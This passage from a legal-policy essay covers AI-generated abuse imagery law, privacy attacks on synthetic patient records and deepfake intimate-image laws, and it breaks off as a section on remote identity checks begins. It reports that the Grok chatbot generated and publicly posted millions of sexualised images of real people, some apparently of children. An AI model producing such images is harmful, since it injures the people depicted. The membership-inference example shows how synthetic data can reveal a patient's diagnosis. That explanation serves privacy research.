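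The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, a bill that was still in committee in July 2026, would abolish the defence. Someone who possessed a realistic generated image that was not obscene could then be convicted, and a court would have great difficulty reconciling that conviction with the 2002 decision. The ENFORCE Act is less likely to conflict with the decision. It would extend to convictions under section 1466A some of the consequences that already follow child pornography convictions, such as sex offender registration. The Senate passed it in December 2025, and the House had not yet acted on it as of August 2026.

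### Laws that look only at the picture

English law avoids the problem of proof by making an image's appearance the test. In 1994 Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If a pseudo-photograph gives the impression that the person in it is a child, the court treats it as showing a child. It is a crime to make, distribute or possess an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, even at home. A separate offence, created in 2009, covers drawings and cartoons and carries a lower maximum sentence.

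Parliament could go this far because British courts cannot strike down its statutes. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, but it allows restrictions necessary to prevent crime or protect other people.

The English rule would still work if nobody could tell real images from generated ones, because the jury only has to look at the picture. But an invented person has no date of birth, so the jury has to guess her age from her appearance and may mistake a character meant to be an adult for a child. The rule also doesn't help investigators find victims, since a British officer with an unfamiliar image has as much trouble as an American one telling whether there is a real child to find.

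The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse also covers "realistic images" of children. But it allows member states to exempt someone who makes such an image solely for private use, without using pictures of real abuse and without any risk that it will spread. Those states can reach something like the result in *Stanley* through legislation rather than a court ruling. In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a revised directive that expressly covers AI-generated material, and in June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a version that would also criminalise AI systems designed for child abuse offences.

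Many American states have adopted definitions closer to the English one. By July 2026 at least thirty had amended their laws to cover AI-generated material, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Alabama requires the image to be "virtually indistinguishable" from a picture of an actual minor, while California refers to what "appears to be a person under 18 years of age". The First Amendment binds the states as well as Congress, so the 2002 decision also limits a state's use of such a law against an image that is neither obscene nor of a real child.

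### Rules for the image generators

Lawmakers have also begun to regulate the software. In February 2025, the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed up to five years in prison for anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies an image generator designed to produce child abuse images. Wyoming punishes people who develop such systems, and Texas punishes anyone who uses a child's image intending to train one. Prosecutors in these cases must prove what the tool was for, so it does not matter whether a particular picture shows a real child.

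Such offences do not cover a general-purpose image generator that will produce abuse images against its developer's wishes. The developer can test for this directly only by prompting the model for such an image, and if the model produces one, the developer may have committed a crime. American federal law makes no exception for research or testing. The National Association of Attorneys General suggests a safe harbour modelled on the Justice Department's charging policy for computer crime, under which prosecutors do not charge security researchers who test systems in good faith.

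In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under set safeguards. The amendment would permit testing but not require it. The children's charity NSPCC urged ministers to make testing compulsory, which would create a process-based duty. A regulator could then check whether a firm had tested its model and fixed any problems it found, without deciding whether any child was real. But a test covers the model as the developer released it, and users can modify an open model afterwards. Testing is therefore likely to be most effective for services that run the model on their own computers.

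## Synthetic patient records and rules that protect research subjects

Medical researchers usually need approval, and often consent, before they can use patients' records. A hospital can now train a generative model on those records and give researchers the invented patient records it produces. An outsider can sometimes still identify the real patients the model learned from, even though research ethics and privacy rules seem to have nobody to protect when the patients are invented, as with a generated performer or a generated child.

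### Two laws that require a real person

Many US federal agencies have adopted the same research ethics rules, known as the Common Rule, for research they conduct or support. Before a study starts, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) weighs the risks to the people studied. Researchers must also obtain informed consent from those people unless the board waives it.

These protections depend on there being a "human subject". The Code of Federal Regulations defines one as a living individual about whom a researcher collects information through direct contact, or "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily tell whose it is.

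The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "personal data", meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation that handles such data needs a legal ground and must tell the people concerned. The rules for health data are stricter. Under Recital 26, part of the law's preamble, a person is identifiable if anyone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify her, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The law does not cover anonymous information.

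Long before generative AI, researchers could avoid many of the rules that protect research subjects by removing names and other identifiers from real records. But each row still described one patient, and outsiders sometimes worked out who that was. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers compared hospital data from Washington State with 81 news stories about people in hospital and identified 35 patients from their postcodes, diagnoses and admission dates.

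### Why universities skip the review

A generator learns patterns in patient records, such as how blood pressure varies with age and diagnosis, and produces new rows that follow those patterns but don't correspond to particular patients. A good synthetic table has roughly the same averages and correlations as the original, though no row is a copy of anyone's record.

Washington University in St. Louis has offered its researchers synthetic patient data since 2018 through the MDClone platform, which draws on hospital and clinic records going back to 2010. The university does not classify use of the synthetic data as human subject research, and its researchers told the trade publication Healthcare Innovation that they therefore don't need IRB approval for each new study. Anyone who wants the original records does need IRB approval.

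The university's reason is that the synthetic data contain no protected health information. That term comes from HIPAA, the American health privacy law, but the Common Rule's test is whether the researcher could readily identify a living person. The two tests usually give the same result, but they could differ if a synthetic record matched a real patient so closely that a doctor who had treated her would recognise her.

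Someone also has to use the real records to train the generator. Both laws can apply at that point, even if neither applies to the researcher who later downloads the synthetic records.

### Working out who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. Suppose an HIV clinic publishes a synthetic table, and a man wants to know whether a colleague is a patient there. He knows that she is 34, weighs 61 kg and has a resting pulse of 88. The closest synthetic row describes a 34-year-old who weighs 62 kg and has a pulse of 88, so the differences add up to 1. He does the same for several people he knows never attended the clinic, and their closest rows are between 5 and 9 away. The much closer match suggests that the model was trained on her record. Since everyone in the training data had HIV, he has probably learned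 her diagnosis.

How sure he can be depends on how likely she was to be a patient before he ran the test. Suppose a distance of 3 or less picks out 40% of the clinic's patients and wrongly picks out 10% of other people. If half the people he tests are patients, about 80% of those he picks out will be patients. If only 1% are patients, 10,000 tests will pick out 40 patients and 990 other people, so less than 4% of those he picks out will be patients.

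Researchers usually test the first situation, which is the worst case for the hospital. They often report the AUROC, the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen training patient a higher score than a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues trained four kinds of generator on American intensive-care records containing nine measurements, including heart rate and blood pressure. They varied the number of training records, generated 20,000 synthetic ones each time, and ran a range of published attacks. No attack did better than chance when the generator had more than 500 training records. Several succeeded below that number because the generators had begun reproducing individual patients' records.

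The researchers also gave each attack the real training data instead of the synthetic data, which should have made its task easy. Two attacks still failed once there were more than 250 records, and another did no better than chance at 16,000, so their failure on the synthetic data is little evidence that the data were safe. Most of the other attacks passed this check, so the main result is still meaningful, but it comes from one dataset and from attacks that other researchers may improve.

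Other studies disagree about how much synthetic data reveal. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.502 across four diseases, which is no better than guessing. In *RareGraph-Synth* (2025), a new generator for very rare diseases scored 0.53, while older generators scored 0.71 or more. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial leakage from diffusion models that produce tables. Its attack uses only the models' output, hiding one value in a person's record at a time and measuring how well the synthetic data predict it. The risk depends on the generator, the number of patients and the attack, so nobody can assume that a table is safe merely because it is synthetic.

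### Why rare patients are most at risk

A generator trained on the records of thousands of 60-year-olds with diabetes would produce much the same output if one record were missing. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an unusually young patient who has a rare genetic condition and lives in a small region. Her record may be the generator's only source for that combination, so if the combination appears in the synthetic table, it probably came from her. An acquaintance could search for it and read the rest of her record.

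A privacy test that averages over all patients can miss a leak confined to a small group. Tapre (2026), in *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*, deliberately released every training record from a small group in a table of American hospital visits by people with diabetes. The group made up 3% of the table, and an attack recovered all 1,678 of its records. The table still passed the overall test for that attack because the test tolerated a leak of 5%. The overall leak is the group's share of the table multiplied by the proportion of the group that is exposed. At that tolerance, exposing every member of a group smaller than 5% of the table would not by itself make the table fail.

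Tapre planted that leak. When he tested several common generators on a table of bank customers, none leaked more than the tolerance allowed. But a standard method that enlarges a rare group by blending pairs of its similar records exposed between 15% and 19% of the group's members, and the resulting table also passed the overall test.

Testing each group separately solves this problem, but many groups are too small to test reliably. Suppose an attack wrongly flags 1% of outsiders, and a group leaks at exactly the 5% limit. The attack will then flag each member with a probability of about 6%. The group needs at least 49 members before the chance of flagging nobody falls below one in twenty. To clear a safe group reliably, the tester needs 152 members. Many rare diseases have fewer patients than that at any one hospital, so the patients most at risk are also the hardest to test for. Tapre sells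 a product for releasing synthetic tables, but he fully discloses that all three versions of his group-by-group test rejected safe data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a generator produces. Imagine training it twice, once on a dataset D that includes a particular patient and once on a dataset D′ without her. For any set of possible outputs S, the process M must satisfy

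P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with her record as without it. Suppose an attacker initially puts the odds that she was in the data at even. If ε is about 1.1, seeing the output can raise those odds to at most 3 to 1. If ε is 8, they can rise to nearly 3,000 to 1, so the guarantee offers little protection. Developers do use such values. Zhumagambetov and colleagues describe synthetic financial data, produced with a claimed ε of 8, in which researchers found real names and phone numbers.

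The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and it protects unusual patients as well as typical ones. But to provide it, developers usually have to limit each record's influence and add random noise during training, which can make training unstable and the synthetic data less useful. Zhumagambetov and colleagues doubt that this is worthwhile for a generator trained on many patients.

Noise that hides unusual patients harms research into rare conditions most, because it also hides what doctors could learn from those patients. Asiaee and colleagues reduce the influence of unusual records but not ordinary ones. This made privacy attacks on unusual patients much less successful in simulations, but the benefit varied across three real datasets.

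### What European law counts as personal

Whether a synthetic table is personal data may depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this approach to a different kind of data in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to identify their writers. Some of the writers complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed that it should have. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023.

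The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in September 2025 and sent the case back. It ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way of identifying anyone. But the SRB could identify the writers, and its duty to inform them arose when it collected their comments. That duty did not depend on whether Deloitte could later identify them. The case concerned a separate law for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that this law's definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's.

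The Court did not discuss synthetic data, but its reasoning suggests that a hospital must comply with the GDPR when it trains a generator on its patients' records, while a researcher who receives the output may not have to. That would depend on what other data the researcher could obtain. Zhumagambetov and colleagues found that attackers did about as well with records from other American hospitals as with spare records from the dataset used in training. A hospital that publishes a synthetic table online also has to consider everyone who might download it, including people with far more data than the intended researcher.

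In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not become personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. As White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, Europe's data protection authorities objected, and the EDPS warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. As of 22 October, the European Parliament had not settled its position, so the final text was undecided.

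The member states' version would also allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* that this creates "massive loopholes for AI". That provision could matter more than the definition for patients whose records train a generator, because the GDPR protects them most clearly at the training step.

### Should the law reward synthetic data?

Supporters argue that synthetic data let more researchers work with less risk. In *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a white paper from a European data industry association, Yalic argues that they can ease data shortages and help hospitals collaborate, and calls for clearer law. A hospital would have less reason to spend money making synthetic records if they carried the same duties as real ones. Zhumagambetov and colleagues go further and argue that synthetic clinical data can count as anonymous if the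 generator had enough training records and attacks on it fail.

Synthetic records protect patients by lowering the privacy risk, but other methods can lower it too. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* tested one synthetic version of a dataset and two versions anonymised by conventional methods. All three reduced the risk, and one of the conventional methods gave the most consistent protection. A law that exempted records just because they are synthetic would discourage hospitals from using a conventional method that may sometimes be safer.

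Critics reply that synthetic data move the risk elsewhere. The patients whose records train the generator may never hear about it, and once the synthetic table exists, no review board considers the purpose of each new study. A table can also harm people without identifying anyone. If it shows that a small community has a high rate of some illness, an insurer or employer could treat all its members worse. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it is designed to preserve facts about groups.

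Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so a board might well have approved the same study on real records. This weakens the point about groups as an argument for keeping ethics review. The loss of control over training is more serious, because it affects patients whom both laws were meant to protect.

Synthetic data can also harm patients with rare conditions by leaving them out. In Tapre's tests, one common generator produced a table of 4,521 rows with at most two from the rare group, when about 136 would have matched the original. That table leaks almost nothing about the rare group, but it is also nearly useless for finding a drug's side effects in those patients.

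### Regulating how the data are made

A process-based duty would apply the legal test when someone trains the generator. The hospital would have to justify its use of the records, measure the risk to small groups, and document the method before releasing anything. This suits the problem because differential privacy is a property of the training process, and nobody can confirm it from the finished table. An inspector also can't tell from the table alone whether a record is invented or is a real patient's record relabelled as synthetic, but she could detect relabelled records by comparing the table with the training records.

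Parts of such a system already exist. *Governance considerations for the use of synthetic data* (Warren, 2024), guidance published by Britain's National Health Service, treats the creation, disclosure and use of synthetic data as separate matters that each need legal and ethical thought. For *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data*, a study of patients' risk of falling, researchers worked with Berlin's data protection authorities on ways to spread the risk of re-identification fairly across groups of patients.

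It is hard to decide when a synthetic dataset is private enough to pass. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* argues that no robust, objective method can certify a synthetic dataset as anonymous, and that many published studies never evaluate the privacy risk. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* finds that common measures of membership risk combine contradictory assumptions about the attacker. If regulators required a single score, hospitals could meet it with an average that hides the risk to patients in a rare group.

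Regulators could instead vary the conditions of release. A hospital could publish a table freely if every group in it were large enough to test and had passed. It could keep data on smaller groups in a secure system, where approved researchers work under supervision, or release the data only with a strong differential privacy guarantee. That would preserve some research on rare diseases without relying on a test that cannot work for so few patients. If attacks improved, the hospital could also close the secure system, whereas it could not recall a table that people had already downloaded.

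## Consent and sexual images of real people

In American law, an altered sexual photograph of a child is criminal because a real child appears in it. Adults can agree to pose for sexual pictures and to let other people see them, so laws that protect adults depend instead on whether the person shown consented.

Every American state now bans sharing someone's sexual pictures without their consent, which people used to call revenge porn. Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* reports that South Carolina was the last to do so, in 2025. New York's 2019 statute, for example, required the prosecutor to prove that a picture exposed the victim's own intimate parts or showed her in sexual conduct, that someone took it when she reasonably expected it to stay private, and that the defendant published it without her consent in order to harm her. The typical offender was a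 former partner who still had old photographs. The photograph proved that the private moment had happened, so the court had to decide only who had shared it and whether she had agreed.

### Patrick Carey's videos

Between 2019 and 2021, more than a dozen women in New York found faked sexual videos of themselves. Patrick Carey, a former classmate, had taken photographs from their social media accounts and put their faces onto the performers in pornographic videos (Mohlin, 2025, *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*). He posted the videos with the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers, and encouraged strangers to contact them.

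New York had no law against altered sexual images of adults. The bodies in the videos belonged to other people, nobody had filmed the women in private, and the pictures of their faces came from their own accounts. Prosecutors could proceed only after they identified one video of a victim who had been under age, which let them use the law on child abuse images. Carey went to jail and received ten years' probation. New York extended its statute to altered images in 2023.

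Mohlin lists 22 states that had made such images a crime by 2025, but the states define the crime differently. Delaware's definition includes "generative adversarial network techniques", an older method in which one program makes pictures while a second tries to spot the fakes. Most image generators now work differently, and the law covers them only because it adds "or other digital technology". Texas at first banned only videos made with intent to deceive, so still pictures and openly labelled fakes fell outside the law. Mohlin would define the crime by what the image shows, whatever software produced it, and would give no defence to people who attach a disclaimer.

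### What makes an image "of" someone

People usually consent to something they do or let others do to them. Carey's victims had done nothing they could have agreed to or refused, and it isn't obvious why he needed their permission to rearrange pictures anyone could see.

In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn argues that consent to a sexual image is separate from consent to the act it shows. A couple whose landlord hides a camera in their bedroom, for example, have consented to sex but not to being recorded. A person can therefore be entitled to refuse a sexual image even if the act never happened.

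She rejects two simpler explanations, privacy and defamation. If the original photograph was public, the maker of a deepfake has not intruded on anything private or revealed anything true. Defamation requires damage to someone's reputation, but a fake can be objectionable even if nobody in the depicted woman's society would think less of her for having the kind of sex it shows.

The remaining difficulty is deciding when an image is of a particular person. Benn identifies two ways an image can be connected to someone. One is likeness, meaning that people can recognise the person in the image. The other is what Benn calls a material connection, in which a photograph is a physical trace of the person who stood in front of the camera, as a footprint is of a foot. A photograph of a woman from the neck down is still a photograph of her, even if she could not pick it out herself.

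An image may need more than likeness to depict someone. Benn uses Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it has not depicted him. A deepfake made from someone's photographs both resembles that person and has a causal link to them through the photographs. Editing does not automatically break that link. Victorian studios routinely retouched portraits, and phones now apply filters before they take the picture. But Benn accepts that the link can break. If someone used a single pixel from a holiday photograph to set the skin colour in a pornographic picture, the person photographed would probably have no claim.

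On Benn's view, Carey also needed the consent of the performers in his source videos. They presumably agreed to make those films, but he used their photographed bodies to make different ones. Most statutes ignore such performers. A law that protects only recognisable people would help a performer only if viewers could identify her by something like a tattoo.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress adopted a national rule in the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. The Act's criminal ban covers both authentic and synthetic images (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The Act calls a synthetic image a "digital forgery" and defines it as an intimate picture of an identifiable individual, made or altered by software or other technical means. A reasonable person viewing the picture as a whole must be unable to distinguish it from an authentic picture of that individual.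 Intimate pictures include those that show uncovered genitals, a bare female nipple, or sexual conduct.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a digital forgery of an adult online without her consent if the publisher intends to harm her or does harm her, and psychological harm is enough. It exempts matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, the same as for an authentic picture, and threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months.

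For an authentic picture, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant knew or should have known that the victim expected privacy when it was made. Congress left that requirement out for forgeries, since the scene never happened and the victim could not have expected privacy in it. Instead, it required that a forgery be indistinguishable from an authentic picture, although, as Rothman observed, a fake can humiliate someone without fooling anybody. A defendant could argue that a visible "made with AI" caption makes the picture distinguishable.

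The Act's separate removal duty has applied since 19 May 2026 to websites and apps that mainly carry material posted by users. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform must let people report intimate images, and must remove a reported image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the person shown believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication.

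The duty covers authentic and forged images alike, so a platform can comply without working out whether an image is real, and the person reporting it does not have to say which it is. The rule would therefore still work if nobody could tell the two apart. It also spares a woman from having to prove to a stranger that the body in an image is not hers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (FTC, 2026) threatens civil penalties of $53,088 per violation and advises platforms to give each removal request a reference number. The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, objecting that the companies had no process for removing images. A company could meet that objection by adding a complaint form and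 still keep producing the nudes. If it sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it, there may be nothing on its site to remove. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the removal duty yet, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the duty is constitutional.

### False complaints

Critics of the Take It Down Act object that people will use it to remove lawful material. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he intended to use the law for himself. A platform cannot easily check that the person complaining is the person in the picture, or that she never agreed to its publication. American copyright law also makes platforms remove material on request, but it lets the uploader contest the removal and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. The Take It Down Act does neither, and it protects platforms that remove a lawful picture in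 good faith.

The penalties also encourage removal. If a platform thinks a complaint has only a 1% chance of being valid, and ignoring a valid complaint costs the full $53,088, leaving the picture up has an expected cost of about $531. Few single pictures earn a platform that much, so it will usually take the picture down without investigating.

Supporters can reply that delay does more damage than a mistaken removal, because no order can recall a picture once others have copied it. The Act also covers only intimate images, which a moderator can recognize at a glance, so a politician who reports a news article or an unflattering but clothed photograph has not made a valid request. This limit largely answers the fear of political censorship, but it does not help adult performers and sex educators, whose lawful work looks exactly like what the Act covers.

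The available data come from before the duty took effect. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied copyright takedown requests in 2016 and found that about 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, while more than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity. Most of those requests came from automated systems working for large rights holders, so the rate for intimate images could be very different. However, evidence from 2024 supports the duty, because it suggests that platforms can act quickly when the law gives them a reason to. Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity within three weeks.

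The FTC's figures are unlikely to show how often platforms remove lawful pictures. The FTC (2026) says its website accepts complaints about platforms that fail to remove images or have no process for requests. The site has no equivalent for people whose lawful pictures have been removed. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and let the uploader contest a removal afterwards. This would protect performers and produce a count of disputed requests, but some victims would then have to face the person who posted the picture.

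### Grok

A duty to remove an image begins only after someone has published it. In late December 2025, the social network X made sexual images of real people much easier to produce by letting users edit posted pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users asked Grok to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing, and it posted the results publicly, often under the woman's own photograph.

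The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X in the 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or some 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Sampling error should be only about 30,000 either way for the main estimate. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more, because the group included images of people in underwear or swimwear. It also could not tell who had consented or which original photographs were already revealing. The count therefore does not fully support Euronews's (2026) description of "millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images".

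Many of the pictures that caused the outcry were probably not "intimate" under the Take It Down Act, an American federal law, because they showed people in bikinis, which cover the parts of the body that the Act lists. The Act's removal duty was also still four months from taking effect. Its criminal offence was already in force, but it applies only to a person who knowingly publishes a picture, and a company whose software posts one at a user's request can deny knowing about it.

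X first restricted the feature to paying users, then announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Those changes did not cover Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

Britain threatened to ban X and Grok, and its communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. The European Commission began its own investigation that month under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* notes that this law could cover Grok because it was built into a platform, but would not cover a separate undressing app. In the United States, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing sexual images of people without their consent.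 The Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue, but the House did not take it up at the time.

### The British offence of creating an image

Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a realistic intimate image of another adult without her consent, unless the maker has a reasonable excuse or reasonably believes that she consents. Asking someone else to make one is also an offence. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the maker showed the image to anyone or meant to upset her. English law also counts an image of a person in her underwear as intimate, so it covers more of what Grok's users were requesting than the American Act does.

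People disagree about whether making such images privately should be a crime. In a Harvard Gazette interview, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet sets out the view that what people imagine and do alone is not the government's business until they distribute it. American courts have accepted a version of that argument for obscene images kept at home. Benn's account supports the British rule, since she holds that making the image is wrong whether or not anyone else sees it. But that rule is harder to enforce than a ban on distribution, because a man who runs an open model on his own computer leaves little for police to find unless he shares the picture or they search his computer for some other reason.

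### Bans on the tools

Lawmakers have also tried to stop the tools themselves, and they have chosen three different tests.

British ministers announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025 and put it into the Crime and Policing Bill. The ban depends on what a tool is for. That test suits an app that advertises undressing as its main feature, but it would probably not cover Grok, which people also use to write emails. The same bill carried a 48-hour removal rule, which *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes as enacted by October 2026.

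The European Union's test is whether an AI system's maker took adequate precautions. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without her "explicit consent for that generation or manipulation" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Permission to take or post a photograph does not count, so the EU has in effect adopted Benn's distinction. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a provider may still sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards against such images, and the ban also covers those who use a system to make them. The fine can be up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban was part of a package of amendments to the Act published in July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*).

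The meaning of "adequate" is not yet settled. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before they can read the final version. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This shows that those nine sites had not withdrawn in advance, but one day is too short to judge the law.

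Shultz and colleagues had already doubted that rules aimed at large companies would reach these sites. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that placed a link to an undressing tool beside their portrait or biography, and many of the remaining results were traces in search indexes. The one-in-six figure is therefore a better measure of how many women are exposed to this trade than of how many are victims of finished images. A search by name also misses any picture posted without one. The researchers want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to share responsibility, because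 most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU.

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, depends on what the generated image shows. It forbids website operators and software developers to let users generate realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph did not. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation, and other reports describe that as the maximum.

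xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused twice to block it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner than three months after the law passed. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit halted enforcement while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was a single sentence without reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports. So neither court has decided whether a state may ban such a tool.

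### How much a toolmaker should answer for

Tushnet describes a range of possible rules. At one end, only the user is responsible, which is how American law generally treats guns. At the other, the toolmaker acts as an insurer and pays whenever someone misuses the tool, however hard it tried to prevent that. She considers the second an unusual way to assign liability. A fault rule falls between the two, and the toolmaker pays only if it took too little care. The EU's exception for adequate safeguards is close to a fault rule, and Minnesota's penalty for each image is closer to strict liability.

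A fault rule and a strict rule lead to different results when a safeguard works well but not perfectly. Suppose users try a million times to undress real people and a filter stops 99.9% of the attempts. A thousand images still get through. Under a fault rule, the company owes nothing if a regulator considers the filter adequate, and the people pictured bear the harm. Under a strict rule with Minnesota's maximum penalty, the company could owe $500 million.

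Strict liability gives the company a reason to keep improving the filter after it meets the official standard, and the company usually knows better than any regulator what improvements are possible. Strict liability also simplifies the evidence, because an enforcer has to show that the tool produced the picture but does not have to judge whether the engineers were careful.

A law that penalizes companies for generating sexual images of real people works badly if the penalty far exceeds the harm or the forbidden category is vague. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports xAI's complaint that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion, and that the law might cover pictures of shirtless men and harmless swimwear photos. The $50 billion figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image, but a company facing even a fraction of that would sensibly refuse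 most requests involving bare skin, including lawful ones for art or medicine. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for xAI or for undressing apps, also considers the law "ridiculously overbroad".

A fault rule discourages lawful uses less than strict liability does, but it depends on a regulator able to test the safeguards, and a company may stop improving them once it passes. The two rules could be combined. Strict liability could apply to companies that sell undressing as a service, and the public would lose little, since the only lawful use is by customers who want nude pictures of themselves. Companies that offer general image generators could be liable only if they failed published tests, with a duty to fix weaknesses that victims report. Neither rule would do much about open models, which, as Tushnet points out, people with some computer science knowledge can retrain on pornography.

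### Faces that belong to nobody, or to several people

All these laws protect an identifiable person, but an image generator can produce a figure whose identity is uncertain. Suppose a man generates a sexual picture of an invented woman, and a stranger recognises her own face in it. He did not intentionally make an image of her, so he is probably not guilty of the British offence. On Benn's account he is like Putnam's ant, provided he used no picture of her.

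An American platform would have more difficulty, because her request could be sincere and nothing on the screen would show that it was mistaken. Such requests may not be rare. If one person in a million looks enough like an invented face for friends to mistake one for the other, about 340 Americans do, and any of them could have the picture removed.

A man might instead feed photographs of two female colleagues into a generator and ask for one face that combines them. If people can recognise both women, both should have a claim, and permission from one would not be enough. If nobody can recognise either, the usual statutes protect neither, even though he deliberately used photographs of both. Benn would say each woman has some claim, which weakens as the likeness fades. A law based on which pictures went into the image could cover this case, but an investigator would need the maker's files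 to prove which pictures he used.

The same reasoning is hard to limit when applied to training data. Benn notes that if the chain between a person and an image never breaks, everyone whose photographs trained a generator could object to any pornography it produces. She leaves open where to draw the line, and how to treat a fully synthetic image that someone makes to depict a particular person without using her photograph.

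Differential privacy, the method that limits how much one patient's record can affect synthetic data, suggests a way to decide when a sexual image requires a real woman's consent. The test is whether removing her photographs from the training data would noticeably change the face in the picture. If the generator would have produced almost the same picture without them, her connection to it is too slight to require her consent. Applying this test exactly would mean retraining the model without her photographs, which is impractical for a large generator. It is more realistic when someone has adapted a model with a few dozen pictures of particular people, and those pictures are then the best evidence of whom he meant to show.

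## Proving identity to a bank from a distance

A bank that receives a picture of an applicant has to establish who she is, but an impostor can now use generative AI to forge such evidence.

### What a bank must find out

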